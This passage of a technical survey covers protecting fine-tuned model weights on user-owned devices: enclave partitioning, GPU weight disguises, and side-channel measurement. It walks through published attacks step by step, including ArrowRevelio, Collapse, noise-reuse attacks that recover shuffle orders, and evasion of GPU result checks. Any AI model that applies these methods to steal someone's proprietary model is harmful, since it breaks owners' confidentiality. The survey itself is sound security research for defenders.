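The enclave can compute only *rs* in advance. It must compute *qs* and *rk* while the user waits, which takes as much computation as the original multiplication. Li and colleagues therefore replace some attention steps with a simpler version that multiplies inputs only by fixed weights. The simpler version is less accurate, so they let training determine which steps to replace.

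### Choosing what to hide by simulating the attack

More recent work has tried to make partition safe for models that are already trained. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, choose individual tensors, which are blocks of weights within layers, from anywhere in the network. They give each tensor a score:

criticality = importance in training × (1 − similarity to the public model).

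The first factor measures how much changes to the tensor's weights reduced the model's errors during training, on average per weight. For the second, the researchers compare heat maps showing which parts of a picture most influence the private and public versions of the tensor. If the maps are almost the same, the score is close to zero, because the attacker could download the public version as a good substitute.

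TensorShield then simulates attacks with different numbers of high-scoring tensors hidden, looking for a selection that keeps the surrogate's accuracy within about one percentage point of the black-box level. To save time, it evaluates each selection from the early stages of the surrogate's training.

With TensorShield, the surrogates were on average only 1.03 times as accurate as black-box ones across four networks and four datasets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this took hiding about 8% of the weights. Hiding the last four layers covered more than 85% of the weights but did not keep surrogates close to black-box accuracy, so the number of hidden weights is a poor measure of a partition's safety. On a development board for mobile devices, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. Some of this speed comes from disguising certain critical tensors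 and running them on the GPU, so part of TensorShield's security depends on the disguise.

TensorShield is open to the same objection as the earlier partitions, because the weights it leaves readable (the other 92% in the ResNet-18 example) were trained on private data. TensorShield selects which tensors to hide by simulating a standard copying attack, and its evaluation uses the same type of attack. An attacker with more queries or a better training method might learn more from the readable weights. The model owner could repeat the selection against stronger attacks, but couldn't take back weights that had already reached customers' phones.

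The values that cross the boundary may be a more immediate weakness. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker who can see the inputs and outputs of a hidden convolutional layer can calculate its weights by solving linear equations. TensorShield masks only the intermediate values it identifies as useful for membership inference, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 it masked none. Its simulated attacker uses the readable weights and the model's labels but doesn't try to solve for the hidden weights in this way. Before relying on TensorShield, the maker of the skin-cancer app should either test that attack too or mask every value that enters or leaves a hidden tensor, which would be slower.

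## Can an untrusted GPU compute with disguised weights?

A phone's GPU can do a private model's multiplications without receiving the true weights. The enclave gives the GPU disguised weights, then corrects the GPU's answers so that they are right. Researchers call this weight obfuscation. Some versions add little arithmetic to the enclave's work, but by September 2026 researchers had broken most of those and rebuilt models almost as accurate as the originals.

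TEESlice doesn't need to disguise the weights it gives to the GPU, because they are already public. Weight obfuscation is meant for ordinary fine-tuned models, such as the one in our skin-cancer app, in which the private data has affected every layer.

The weights of a linear layer form a matrix *W*, in which each column holds one neuron's weights. To run the layer, the phone has to multiply an input *X* by *W*. With weight obfuscation, this takes three steps:

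1. The enclave releases a disguised matrix, O(W).
2. The GPU calculates X·O(W) and returns the result.
3. The enclave uses its secret key to turn that result into XW.

Zhou and colleagues set three requirements for a disguise. The enclave must recover XW exactly, the disguise must resist model extraction, and the enclave must do far less work than it would take to compute XW directly. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting the last two requirements together.

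### Why a random mask saves no work

The most obvious disguise is to add a secret random number to every weight. If *R* is a matrix of such numbers, the GPU receives W + R and returns

X(W + R) = XW + XR.

The enclave then subtracts *XR*. An attacker who sees *W* + *R* learns almost nothing about *W* if the random numbers in *R* are large enough. But *R* is as big as *W*, so calculating *XR* takes the enclave as long as calculating *XW* itself, without the GPU. The enclave can't calculate *XR* in advance because *X* depends on what the user submits.

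Designers therefore choose disguises whose simple structure lets the enclave undo them quickly. The table shows the enclave's work for one row of input and a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a common size in the language model BERT-base.

| Disguise | What the GPU receives | Enclave's work per row | Schemes that use it |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Random mask | W + R | 589,824 multiplications | None, because it saves nothing |
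| Permutation (shuffling the columns) | WΠ | Reordering only | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling (multiplying each column by a secret number) | WD | 768 divisions | SOTER, TSQP |
| Sparse mask (changing a few weights) | W + S | About 12 multiplications for NNSplitter, 5,900 for Magnitude | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask (adding multiples of a few secret vectors) | W + ABᵀ | 1,536 multiplications per secret vector | LoRO |

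Sparse masks are the easiest of these to understand and attack. NNSplitter changes only about 0.002% of the weights, choosing ones that matter most to the model's accuracy. According to *MirageNet*, an attacker can find the changed weights by sorting all the weights by size. Normal trained weights form a smooth curve, and the changed ones show up as clusters that disrupt it. The attacker can then retrain only those weights.

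### A disguise with two columns

Permutation and scaling change every column, so they look more thorough. Suppose a tiny private layer has two columns, (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The enclave multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 3, which gives (2.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 2.7), and then swaps them. The GPU receives

(0.3, 2.7) and (2.2, 0.2).

If the input is (1, 2), the GPU returns (5.7, 2.6). The enclave swaps the two results back to get (2.6, 5.7), divides them by 2 and 3, and recovers the correct answer, (1.3, 1.9).

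The phone's owner sees only the disguised columns and the GPU's answers. But suppose the model owner fine-tuned this layer from a public backbone with the columns (1.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.0). The attacker can compare directions using cosine similarity, which is the product of two columns divided by their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The similarity equals 1 when two columns point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first disguised column has a similarity of 0.21 to the first public column and more than 0.999 to the second. The other disguised column shows the reverse, which reveals that the two columns were swapped.

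The attacker still doesn't know the scales, but can guess them by shrinking each disguised column to the length of its public match. This produces roughly (1.00, 0.09) and (0.11, 1.00). These columns point in exactly the same directions as the private ones, but their lengths are off by about 10%. The attacker can correct the lengths by training on a few of the model's answers.

The matching is easier with real matrices, which have hundreds of columns. Two unrelated columns with 768 numbers each are usually nearly perpendicular, so the correct match stands out.

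### ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard

ShadowNet (2023) scales and shuffles the filters of convolutional networks. It also adds a dense mask, which would normally take too much computation for the enclave to remove. To reduce that computation, ShadowNet gives the GPU some information about the mask, but Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker can use this information too.

TransLinkGuard, from 2024, shuffles the weights of language models. Most of the shuffling cancels out without any help from the enclave, because one matrix produces values in a shuffled order and the next matrix is in the same order. At one point in each layer, however, the values come out in their normal order, and the enclave has to shuffle them for the next matrix. It adds random noise to the values first, because otherwise the phone's owner could compare them before and after shuffling and work out the secret order. The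 enclave removes the effect of the noise after the GPU's multiplication.

This hides the order from someone who watches the values, but not from someone who compares the weights with a public backbone.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

In 2025 Pengli Wang and colleagues turned the comparison of directions into a general attack, ArrowMatch. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked on five widely used schemes. Fine-tuning usually changes a column's direction only slightly, and shuffling and scaling don't change it. So ArrowMatch finds the public column closest in direction to each disguised one, then adjusts the lengths using labelled examples from the protected model.

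The same researchers proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that changes the directions. It combines the private columns of a matrix at random into one secret vector *v*. Each private column *w* then becomes

p × w + q × v,

with different secret numbers *p* and *q* for each column. Finally, ArrowCloak shuffles the columns.

The enclave can undo this disguise with little computation because every column contains a multiple of the same vector, v. It calculates Xv once for each row of input, subtracts the right multiple of it from each of the GPU's results, and then undoes the scaling and shuffling. Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack did little better than a black-box attack.

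### Why the hardness argument failed

ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as a famous problem in cryptography called Learning with Errors. In this problem, an attacker gets many equations of the form

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e,

in which all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number. The attacker knows *b* and the *a* values and has to find the secret *s* values. Without the small random error *e*, this would be ordinary school algebra. With the errors, cryptographers believe that it is very hard, and they base many encryption methods on it.

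The designers noticed that they could write ArrowCloak in a similar form:

public weights = disguised weights × secret + (public weights − private weights).

ArrowCloak's designers rewrote their problem to look like Learning with Errors, a famous hard problem, with the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. Liu and colleagues found that this resemblance doesn't make ArrowCloak hard to break. Problems of the same form can differ in difficulty. To transfer the hardness, the designers would have had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak quickly could also solve Learning with Errors quickly, which they did not do.

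The rewritten equation also has an arithmetic mistake. To get whole numbers, the designers multiplied each matrix by a large number Δ and rounded. The two sides no longer match, because one side contains a product of two matrices and grows by a factor of Δ², while the other grows only by a factor of Δ.

Learning with Errors also requires the known numbers to be random and the errors to be independent of them. In ArrowCloak, both depend on the private weights. ArrowCloak's designers had checked only whether the errors appeared to follow a bell curve. Liu and colleagues repeated this check, and the errors passed in all 73 protected layers of a BERT model but in only one of 48 layers of an image model. Their attack recovered both models regardless.

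The July 2026 paper on MOSAIC, a later system, independently reported a flaw in the proof. The scheme was also easy to break, which a flawed proof alone doesn't imply.

### Removing the shared mask

In August 2026 Liu and colleagues published ArrowRevelio, an attack that exploits *v*, the vector that keeps ArrowCloak's computational overhead low. The private columns can be pictured as arrows in a room, with *v* pointing straight up. ArrowCloak raises or lowers each arrow's tip by a different amount, which changes the arrow's direction but leaves its shadow on the floor unchanged. It also scales the arrows, which changes the length of their shadows but not the direction. An attacker who works out which way is up can ignore the height and compare the shadows.

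The attack has four stages:

1. It finds the direction in which the disguised columns vary most. This is almost exactly the direction of *v*, because the mask is much larger than the differences between the weights.
2. It removes that direction from both the disguised columns and the public ones.
3. It matches the remaining parts by cosine similarity, choosing the best overall set of one-to-one pairs.
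4. For each pair, it estimates how much of *v* ArrowCloak added and how much it scaled the column, and undoes both.

In the layers that the team measured, its estimate of the direction of *v* was never off by more than 0.032 degrees. The attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns in each of six tests, which covered image classification, text classification, medical image segmentation and image generation. On the four tasks with a standard score, the recovered models performed almost as well as the originals:

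| Model and task | Original's score | Recovered model's score | Same output as the original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT, 100 categories of photographs | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| BERT, positive or negative film reviews | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, the same reviews | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.9% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 89.6% | 87.6% | 98.4% |

The two image generators had no comparable score. Their recovered versions produced the same main subjects but differed in details.

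ArrowRevelio needs no queries or training data, and it took less than 12 seconds on BERT. The attacker only has to save the disguised weights from the GPU's memory and download the correct public backbone. When the backbone was a different GPT-2 model with the same architecture, the attack matched only 0.09% of the columns and the result was about as good as guessing. But an attacker can try several backbones and identify the correct one by its much clearer matches.

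### More secret vectors

ArrowCloak could add combinations of many secret vectors instead of multiples of one. The number of vectors is the rank of the mask. Liu and colleagues tested this on the BERT model for film reviews. They also calculated how much arithmetic the enclave would need to remove the mask, compared with doing all the protected multiplications itself.

| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Same answer as the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
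|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With only two possible answers, agreement of 48% is no better than chance. By that point, the scheme is again much like the fully random mask, and the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would if it ran the protected layers without the GPU.

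Even a rank of 512 may be less safe than the table suggests. ArrowRevelio found the correct order of nearly all the columns without any labelled examples. An attacker who also queried the model could start training from the partly recovered weights, and might do better than the 48% in the table.

### Breaking a whole family at once

By 2026, researchers typically proposed a disguise and showed that known attacks failed on it, and then others designed an attack for that disguise. The LoRO paper, for example, attacked earlier schemes that used permutations, scaling and sparse masks before proposing its own low-rank mask.

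In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues tried to settle the matter for all of these disguises together. They proved that any affordable combination of the four structured disguises, in any order and with any number of repetitions, can be rewritten as

(W + S + L) D Π,

where *S* is a sparse mask, *L* is a low-rank mask, *D* scales the columns and Π shuffles them. An attack on this general form therefore threatens every scheme in the family, including combinations that nobody has proposed yet.

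The attack, Collapse, works because none of these operations completely hides the direction of a column. Shuffling and scaling don't change it. A sparse mask alters too few numbers to change the direction much, and a low-rank mask affects only a few of the column's hundreds of dimensions.

Many schemes change their secret keys every few rounds so that an attacker can't build up observations of one disguise. Collapse exploits these key changes. The private weights stay the same, so each new key gives the attacker another disguised view of them to compare with the last.

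To line up two views, the attacker takes a group of columns from each and counts the independent directions in the two groups combined. Suppose the low-rank masks have rank 2 and each group has 32 columns. If both groups come from the same 32 private columns, the total is 36: 32 private directions plus two from each mask. Each column in the second group without a match in the first adds one to the count. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can work out which columns in the two views correspond.

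With four views lined up, the attacker can identify the directions that come from the low-rank masks and subtract them. The rest of the attack resembles ArrowMatch. The attacker matches the columns to the public backbone, replaces the weights that differ most from it (which the sparse mask probably altered), and trains the result on less than 1% of the original amount of data.

The team tested the attack on the disguises from NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, and on the general form. They used four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, in ten combinations of model and task. The surrogates averaged 90–91% accuracy against every disguise. By comparison, an attacker got 91.1% with fully readable weights, 62.5% with only black-box access, and about 40% by using the disguised weights without undoing the disguise.

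These results come from one run of each test and cover how each scheme changes its weights, not every other protection in the original systems. In the main tests, the sparse mask stayed fixed while the other keys changed. Zhou and colleagues explain how to extend the attack to schemes that change all four keys, but give no measurements for that version.

Changing the keys less often would give the attacker fewer views, but it wouldn't make these schemes safe, because ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio each need only one view.

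### A stronger disguise without a guarantee

Zhou and colleagues also propose a disguise outside this family. Each column that the GPU receives is a mixture of two private columns, so it no longer has the direction of either. The enclave also mixes the rows and changes the input to match. In their tests, the disguise reduced the surrogates' average accuracy from 89.7% to 62.2%, about the same as that of surrogates from a black-box attack.

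They do not claim that the new disguise is secure in general, and offer no formal guarantee against model extraction. They tested it only with the version of Collapse they had already built, and left attacks designed for the new disguise to future work.

The average also obscures some leakage. In five of the nine tests, the surrogate was more accurate than a black-box one, with a ratio as high as 1.31. In others it was less accurate, with a ratio as low as 0.78. These low ratios pull down the average, but they shouldn't reassure a model owner, because an attacker can always ignore the disguised weights and train from the public backbone. A ratio below 1 only means that this attack gave the surrogate a poor starting point.

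The new disguise takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. On the team's prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The GPU's calculations took only about 5 of the 903 milliseconds. The rest was spent disguising the data, moving it in and out of the enclave, and correcting the results. The prototype ran Python in the enclave, so a better implementation should be much faster. But counting multiplications clearly underestimates how long these schemes take in practice.

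Another scheme, GroupCover, also mixes weights and hides column directions better than disguises that need less computation. However, it groups the weights by how close they are to each other instead of at random, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the public backbone may help an attacker guess the groups.

### Noise that repeats

If a model owner trained a model from scratch, these attacks would have no public backbone to compare it with. But *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes a different flaw in some schemes that doesn't depend on a public backbone.

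The flaw comes from the noise that an enclave adds to values before sending them to the GPU, as in TransLinkGuard. As with TEESlice's masks, computing the effect of new noise takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication the enclave offloads to the GPU. For Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and 32 layers, this took more than 70 milliseconds per layer on the team's server, or over two seconds per token.

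A tempting shortcut is to prepare a small set of noise vectors in advance, perhaps ten, along with the effect of each. Whenever the enclave needs new noise *m*, it mixes the ten using random coefficients:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α₁₀n₁₀.

The effect of the new noise is the same mixture of the ten stored effects, so the enclave doesn't need to multiply by *W* again. This cut the time per layer from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 milliseconds. For a prompt of 128 tokens, it cut the wait for the first token from 187 seconds to 3.6 seconds.

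The noise looks different every time, but it is always a mixture of the same ten vectors. Suppose there is only one stored vector and the values are three numbers long. The attacker sends the enclave (0, 0, 0) and gets back pure noise, say (2, 4, 6), so all future noise must be a multiple of (1, 2, 3). The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (3, 7, 9). Subtracting (3, 6, 9) leaves (0, 1, 0), so the enclave moves the first number to the second place. Repeating this for the other positions reveals the whole secret order.

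With ten stored vectors, the attacker needs a little over ten queries to learn the noise, plus one for each position. For Llama-3-8B, the attack took 14,346 queries and 6.2 minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers at that rate. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one layer took 101 minutes. Once the attacker knows the order for one layer, they can unshuffle its weights and attack the next.

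The recovered Llama model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave.

Storing more noise vectors only lengthens the attack in proportion to their number, and Saini and colleagues calculate that a 128 MB enclave could hold at most about 56 per layer. Using a random selection of the stored vectors each time doesn't help either, because the noise is still a mixture of vectors from the same set.

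The team tested this attack on a simulated system like TransLinkGuard, to which they had added the shortcut. They argue that a large language model would need the shortcut to run at a reasonable speed. Their result is therefore a warning about how companies might implement such schemes, and doesn't apply to a version that uses each noise vector only once.

In such a version, the noise and its effects would take up about 2.4 MB per token for this one multiplication in each layer of Llama-3-8B. A 300-token reply would use about 700 MB, which the enclave could encrypt and keep in ordinary storage. At two seconds per token, preparing the noise for that reply would take at least ten minutes, and a phone would probably be slower than the team's server.

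### Checking the GPU's answers

The phone's owner can carry out the attack on TransLinkGuard only by sending the enclave made-up values in place of the GPU's real results. Many analyses, including those of ArrowRevelio and Collapse, assume an attacker who only watches and follows the protocol. An enclave that could reliably detect false results might stop some attackers who break the protocol. It would also prevent malware from changing the model's answers, for instance to make the skin-cancer app miss a melanoma.

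SOTER and TSQP try to detect wrong results from the GPU by hiding test inputs among the real ones. The enclave knows the correct outputs for ten inputs, and it adds random multiples of these inputs together to make a new test input. The layer is linear, so the correct output for the test is the same combination of the known outputs. For example, if the first two inputs have outputs of 4 and 7, then twice the first input plus three times the second should give 29. If the GPU returns anything else, the enclave stops.

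This has the same flaw as the reused noise, because every test is a mixture of the same ten inputs. Saini and colleagues recorded two separate batches of what the enclave sent out, each from slightly more than ten runs. Only the tests had anything systematic in common across the two batches. An attacker can therefore identify the tests by finding the mixtures that both batches could produce, then answer those correctly and change the results for everything else.

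In the team's simulation, this worked every time once the attacker had collected enough runs. But the simulated inputs came from a bell curve. A real model's values may have more in common from one run to the next, which could make the tests harder to pick out. The attacker could probably compensate by recording more batches.

An enclave can avoid this problem by keeping its test secret. TEESlice tests the GPU's answer by multiplying it by a secret vector inside the enclave, so the GPU never receives anything the attacker could recognize as a test.

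*VeriSplit* (2024) is designed for small devices that hand their calculations to other devices nearby. Each helper commits to its results, so it can't change them afterwards, and the device can check only some of them later. VeriSplit also hides the model's weights with masks that cancel out when the device combines the work of several helpers. This seems unsuitable for protecting a model from the phone's owner. If one processor gets the masked weights *W* + *R* and another gets the mask *R*, someone who controls both can subtract one from the other to recover the weights *W*.

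### What has survived

Several proposals use disguises that the published attacks don't cover. They differ greatly in what they assume and in how hard anyone has tried to break them.

*Amulet* keeps the whole model disguised throughout the computation. It multiplies each weight matrix by secret random matrices on both sides, so the GPU can pass disguised values from one layer to the next. The enclave acts only twice, to disguise the user's input and to reveal the final answer. This makes dense random matrices practical, because undoing them after every layer would take too much computation. Steps such as setting negative values to zero don't normally work on disguised values, so Amulet expands these steps into larger matrix calculations and shrinks the results afterwards.

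Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, on networks ranging from ResNet-18 to GPT-2. Running everything in the enclave took eight to nine times as long as Amulet. Amulet's threat model includes an attacker who can submit any number of chosen inputs, a stronger attacker than one who only watches, but it excludes black-box copying.

Amulet presents a proof that the disguised model leaks no information about the original weights. This is a much stronger claim than resisting a list of attacks, but a model owner should check exactly what the proof covers. The enclave disguises the model once, before the user's first request, and the GPU runs that same disguised model on every input, so the weights must stay hidden even after an attacker has watched thousands of chosen inputs pass through all the layers. The tests of ArrowRevelio and Collapse did not include Amulet. Neither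 attack would work on it without major changes, because mixing all the rows and columns hides the directions they rely on, so an attack designed for Amulet would be a more useful test.

*MirageNet* describes ConvShatter, a scheme for convolutional networks that subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each private filter, adds decoys and shuffles all the filters. The GPU computes with all of them, and the enclave recombines the results it needs. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the scheme, has the public backbone and may have up to 10% of the training data. It reports that the best existing attacks did no better than random guessing.

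Those attacks look for clusters and similar directions, but the scheme seems to have a weakness that they don't exploit. Its efficient version subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer, which leaves the differences between filters unchanged. For example, subtracting 3 from weights of 5 and 8 gives 2 and 5, which still differ by 3. An attacker could therefore cancel the mask by subtracting one disguised filter from another, much as ArrowRevelio removes ArrowCloak's shared vector, but would still have to deal with the decoys and the shuffling.

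ConvShatter may also reuse its noise. The setup procedure prepares a correction for a single mask, but the procedure for running the model requires new noise for each input, which would need a new correction. Reusing the old mask would let an attacker cancel it by comparing two inputs. The paper looks unfinished in other ways too, since its abstract gives a 16% reduction in overhead followed by a note to replace this with the real figure. The scheme is not ready to be relied on until its designers clarify these points and test an attack on the differences between filters.

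MOSAIC, released by Chiang and colleagues in July 2026, returns to cryptography. According to a short summary on zkSecurity, it can run models of about 70 billion parameters, and its security rests on Learning with Errors and a related problem. Its designers found the flaw in ArrowCloak's security argument, so they know how such arguments can fail. If their proof is correct, an attacker would have to solve a problem that cryptographers have studied for years, not just find a pattern the designers overlooked. That would be the best kind of evidence for any of these schemes, but the proof is new and other cryptographers need to check it.

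MOSAIC needs far more hardware than a phone has. *Maverick* (2026), which presents another system for using untrusted GPUs, tested MOSAIC on four NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPUs, one trusted and three untrusted. The disguised weights took up about 290 GB. Each token took 479 milliseconds on the untrusted GPUs and 43 on the trusted one. The Maverick system produced tokens 10 to 12 times faster, but it offers different guarantees, and its times don't include preparing its masks.

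MOSAIC also adds a little noise to the model's calculations. The summary reports accuracy close to that of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but a reader objected in a comment below it that a good score on one coding test doesn't show what happens to the errors in very long answers.

For now, MOSAIC is an option for a customer's server, but not for the skin-cancer app. Confidential mode is a strong alternative on servers, since a customer with four NVIDIA H200s could use it to put the whole model inside the trust boundary. In the tests described earlier, it reduced the speed of the similar H100 by 15–17.5%. MOSAIC would make more sense for a customer who has one trusted GPU and several older ones that lack a confidential mode.

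## Does the boundary hold against someone with laboratory equipment?

Putting a whole model in an enclave, partitioning it and disguising its weights all rely on the device owner being unable to see inside the enclave. Someone with the device and laboratory equipment can measure the signals that leak from the chip as it calculates, disturb the chip until it makes a mistake, or read the data that travel between the processor and its memory. Researchers have not yet copied a whole trained model from an edge device by measuring its chip, but keys have been easier to steal. In 2025 a team used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from up-to-date servers, and someone with such a key may be able to obtain an entire model at once.

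### How measurements reveal a weight

A chip's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the numbers it handles. A common approximation is that power rises with a number's Hamming weight, the count of 1s in its binary form. Another is that power rises with the Hamming distance, the count of bits that change when one number replaces another inside the chip.

To run a layer, the chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

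sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ.

An attacker who knows the inputs can work through the weights in order. For each possible value of the next weight, they calculate the resulting total, predict the power use, and compare the prediction with their recordings.

Suppose the first weight is 3 and the attacker submits the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The recorded power levels are 2.1, 1.9, 4.2 and 2.8.

| Guess | Products | Number of 1s in binary | Correlation with the recordings |
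|---:|---|---|---:|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 6, 18, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.99 |

The last column is the usual correlation coefficient between the predictions *p* and the measurements *m*:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² Σ(m − m̄)²),

where the bars mean averages. The attacker can reject 5 but can't yet choose between 3 and 6, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The next addition usually settles the matter, since 3 and 6 lead to different totals.

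Real recordings also pick up everything else the chip is doing, so even the right guess may correlate very weakly. Averaging reduces random noise only by the square root of the number of recordings, so a signal ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many recordings.

An enclave controls which software can read its memory, but the chip still uses power. The same method should therefore work in principle on a model inside an enclave, although the experiments described below measured models running outside one.

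### The architecture is easier to recover than the weights

An attacker can often work out a model's architecture from the overall shape of a recording. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks, convolution produces a repeating pattern and a ReLU step produces a sharp spike. The repetitions suggest the number of layers, and their timing suggests settings such as the size of each layer's grid of weights.

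This is harder, but still possible, on chips that run many calculations at once. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used the radio emissions of a small GPU to identify where one layer ended and the next began. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that a language model generated.

The architecture is often public anyway, and the weight-recovery experiments below all assume that the attacker already knows it.

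### Measuring weights on small chips and GPUs

Weights are easiest to measure on simple chips. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) attacked a microcontroller, a small, slow processor used in many sensors. They first recorded the chip's power use 50,000 times with known random weights to learn how different values affected it. They could then recover one unknown 32-bit weight exactly, succeeding 99% of the time with 171 recordings and every time with 263 or more.

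The network had only 67 weights, and the team attacked the first one, whose input they could choose. They also practised on the same board they attacked. A thief would have to practise on another board of the same type, which might give less accurate results.

*BarraCUDA* measured a much noisier target, two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards running the image network EfficientNet-B0. The researchers removed the heatsinks and placed a small probe next to the electronics. On the Jetson Nano, which stored 16-bit weights, they reported recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, using up to 20 million recordings collected over ten days.

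Analyzing the recordings then took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, a model with five million weights would take one computer 57 years, though many computers could share the work. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices, but this advice doesn't help a model owner whose adversary is the user.

A GPU often multiplies one weight by many inputs at the same time, so *Kraken* predicts the GPU's power use more efficiently by modeling the combined power of 16 such results instead of one. *Kraken* recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on a Jetson Orin Nano. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of recordings per weight. In one example, combining three moments at which the GPU used the same weight reduced this number to just over 10,000.

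| Target | Position of the sensor | Recordings | What the team recovered |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Microcontroller (Fillo and colleagues) | Connected to the board | 171–263, plus 50,000 for practice | One 32-bit weight |
| Jetson Nano (*BarraCUDA*) | Next to the electronics | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| Jetson Orin Nano (*BarraCUDA*) | Next to the electronics | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters from one layer |
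| Jetson Orin Nano (*Kraken*) | At the chip | About 100,000–300,000 | All 288 weights in one layer |
| RTX 4090 desktop GPU (*Kraken*) | One metre away, behind glass | 2 million | Partial information about three weights |

The last row describes a test on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The researchers targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights before each target. That left 5,106 possible values for each target, among which the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. The team considers the attack a proof of concept with little practical use so far, and metal shielding would prevent it. A device owner could remove the shielding, so it mainly protects against a nearby attacker without physical access to the device.

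The near-field attack in *Kraken* also depends on choosing inputs with zeros in the right places, so that only one unknown weight affects each result. This doesn't work on a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the user can't choose freely.

### Why nobody has copied a whole model this way

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, published in November 2026 by a team that includes three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, is more cautious. The team knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. To find out why, they simulated an attacker with noise-free recordings.

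This attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method, but could not recover every weight of a small eight-layer image network exactly, even with 150,000 recordings.

Rounding is one reason. If a calculator keeps only three digits, adding either 0.31 or 0.32 to 215 gives 215, so an attacker who sees only the total can't tell which number was added. The same thing happens when a network adds a small product to a large total, so two neighboring values of a weight can produce identical recordings for every input.

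The other reason is that the data vary less in deeper layers. A network that classifies moles as dangerous or harmless discards details that don't affect the answer, and many of its internal values become zero. If a weight always multiplies zero, it leaves no trace in the recordings. *BarraCUDA* predicted that deeper layers wouldn't need more recordings, but its target had random weights. The later study found that in trained networks, the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with depth.

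But a thief doesn't usually need exact weights. An approximate copy of the eight-layer network matched the original's 84% accuracy after only 5,000 noise-free recordings, because later steps in the network cancelled many of the errors.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free recordings for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
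| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The failed attempt on ResNet-18 cost over $5,000 in computing. Adding a little noise raised the number of recordings needed for the small network about a hundredfold. With as much noise as in *BarraCUDA*'s measurements, recovering even the first layer of a network took more than ten million recordings. Better measurement methods, such as those in *Kraken*, should reduce the number needed.

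Partial recovery can still help an attacker, who can keep the recovered early layers and train the rest with less data than training from scratch would need. This would be less useful against the skin-cancer app, since its public backbone already supplies similar early layers. The backbone could instead help the attacker by narrowing the range of likely values for each weight. That would save a lot of computation but perhaps not many recordings, because neighboring values are the hardest to tell apart.

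If the private part consists only of LoRA weights, the attacker has far fewer numbers to recover. *Kraken* describes this as the most realistic case for a language model. A small private part fits more easily into an enclave, but an attacker also needs fewer measurements to recover it.

The key to an encrypted model is even smaller, and recovering it exposes all the weights at once. Chip designers have had since the 1990s to learn to protect encryption circuits from these attacks, so a real key may be much harder to recover than the simulated one. But a model owner should still check how well the device protects its keys before worrying about individual weights.

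### Making the measurements less useful

*Masking* splits each secret number into random parts and calculates with each part separately. To multiply an input of 3 by a secret weight of 5, a chip could split the weight into 17 and −12, multiply each by 3 to get 51 and −36, and add the results to get 15. It would choose a new split each time, so a recording of either part alone would reveal nothing about the weight.

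The chip also has to protect the values during non-linear steps and when it moves them to and from memory. Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural-network designs whose area-delay product, the chip's area multiplied by its running time, is 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the original design. A chip twice as large that takes two and a half times as long would have a product 5 times the original. An attacker can try to combine measurements of both parts of a masked value, but noise makes this much harder than measuring one number.

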